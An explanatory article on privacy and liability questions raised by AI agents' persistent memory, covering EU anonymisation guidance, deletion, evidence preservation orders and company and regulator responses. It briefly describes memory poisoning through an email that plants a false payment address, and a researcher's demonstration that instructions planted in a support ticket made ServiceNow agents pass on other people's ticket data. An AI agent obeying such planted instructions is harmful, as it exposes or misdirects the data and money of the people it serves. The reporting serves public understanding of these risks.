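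A general lesson falls outside the request only if nobody could reasonably connect it with her. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July, make this test harder for suppliers to meet. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner*, information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, but a processor must take the view of the controller it works for. If the travel company can still recognise the customer, its memory provider cannot treat the lesson as anonymous, even if the provider does not know who she is. Many software contracts let suppliers reuse "anonymised" customer data to improve their products, and the draft would undercut that practice. The EDPB consulted on the draft until 30 October, so the final version may differ.

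*The autonomous governance frontier*, by the British law firm Freeths, says it is technically difficult to remove single facts from a searchable database without making the agent less useful. That may be true, but it gives the company no general exemption. The ICO notes that the work needed depends on where the error or fact is held, and ranges from a simple reset of preferences to a more fundamental fix in a model.

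An American case about an older assistant shows what a regulator may do when copies survive deletion. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping written transcripts of what children had said to Alexa, even after parents asked for deletion. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and settled without a court ruling. A summary written by a model is less direct a copy than a transcript, but the complaint would be similar, that the company said it had deleted something and still had the content.

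### When a court wants the data kept

Deleting a planted memory can also destroy evidence. If the travel company or the assistant's maker erases the false address and the email that planted it, the traveller may be unable to show why the money went to the wrong place.

OpenAI faced a similar conflict in 2025, when *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. In May a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats users had erased. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The order did not cover business customers on the Enterprise plan or developers with a no-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, but it still had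 to keep the logs it had already saved.

The order concerned conversations, and the court did not rule on saved memories. But the same conflict would arise with them, because a user's deletion request does not override a court's order to preserve evidence. The EU's GDPR lets a company keep data that it needs for legal claims, but an American court's order does not automatically count as a legal obligation under it.

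For a single planted entry, the company could stop the harm and still keep the evidence. The GDPR lets a person ask an organisation to restrict her data, which means storing it without otherwise using it, and one ground is that she needs it for a legal claim. The company could move the false address and its source to a sealed copy that the agent cannot search. This works only if the memory system can separate storage from use.

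### What companies have told customers

Companies rarely describe these problems as leaks, and both Sage and Meta played down theirs. According to The Straits Times, a member of Meta's AI team in late September described an early reported mix-up in Muse as a temporary glitch that Meta had fixed the same day. Employees were still reporting similar messages in November.

ServiceNow, whose software runs many companies' help desks, responded differently when a researcher at the security company AppOmni showed that instructions planted in a support ticket could make ServiceNow's agents pass on data from other people's tickets. ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. It then updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and left the feature on by default. The attack did not use memory, but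 the response matters for liability because a business that changes nothing after its supplier's warning will find it harder to call a later leak unforeseeable.

Regulators have obtained firmer promises. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies under the GDPR, announced on 4 December that several companies had planned to train models on private messages collected through agents and had now committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The Insider reported that the regulator had earlier got X to stop training on other people's data gathered by its Grok Bot agent. These promises concern training, so an agent may still save what a user's friend wrote in a private message. The friend probably doesn't know that the agent exists and has no settings page for deleting the entry.

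### Whether people have pulled back

Some banks and retailers block AI agents, according to The Straits Times. Apple tightened its controls on Mac computers in November after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading his private chats. Reuters, working with staff from the messaging service Signal, had also found that Muse could read Signal messages on Android phones and Macs through permissions users granted during setup. The blocks and Apple's controls respond to agents' access and actions, and neither appears to be aimed at persistent memory in particular.

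Employers seem to have become more willing to use agents, at least until late 2025. A PYMNTS survey of large American firms found that the share of chief information officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 percent in August 2025 to 63.3 percent in November, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*. The drop is so large that a change in the respondents or the questions may explain part of it. The survey came before Muse and most of the experiments on memory poisoning.

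Among EU firms that considered using AI in 2025 and decided against it, 52.7 percent gave data protection and privacy as one reason, according to The Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026). The question was about AI in general, not persistent memory.

There is no clear sign that consumers have been deterred. About a quarter of the people who set up a Muse account return to it each day, according to Meta. But Meta gave that figure before Reuters published the employees' complaints, so it can't show whether the complaints affected use. People can also use an assistant without trusting its memory, especially where memory is on by default. Meta and OpenAI could give a more direct measure of trust by publishing how many users turn memory off or delete entries after reports of a leak, but neither appears to have done so.

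Survey evidence on memory itself is thin. The figures above do not show whether people would let an assistant remember their shopping preferences but not their health, or whether they would accept a shared memory at work. The ICO is researching public views on personalised AI (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). The ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority advise people to find out how to switch off, edit or delete an agent's memory, and to think before sharing information about others.

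William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, argues that the benefits of agents will last only if people can trust how the technology uses their information. So far, the available figures neither confirm nor contradict this prediction. The ICO plans to publish its guidance on agents in spring 2027.
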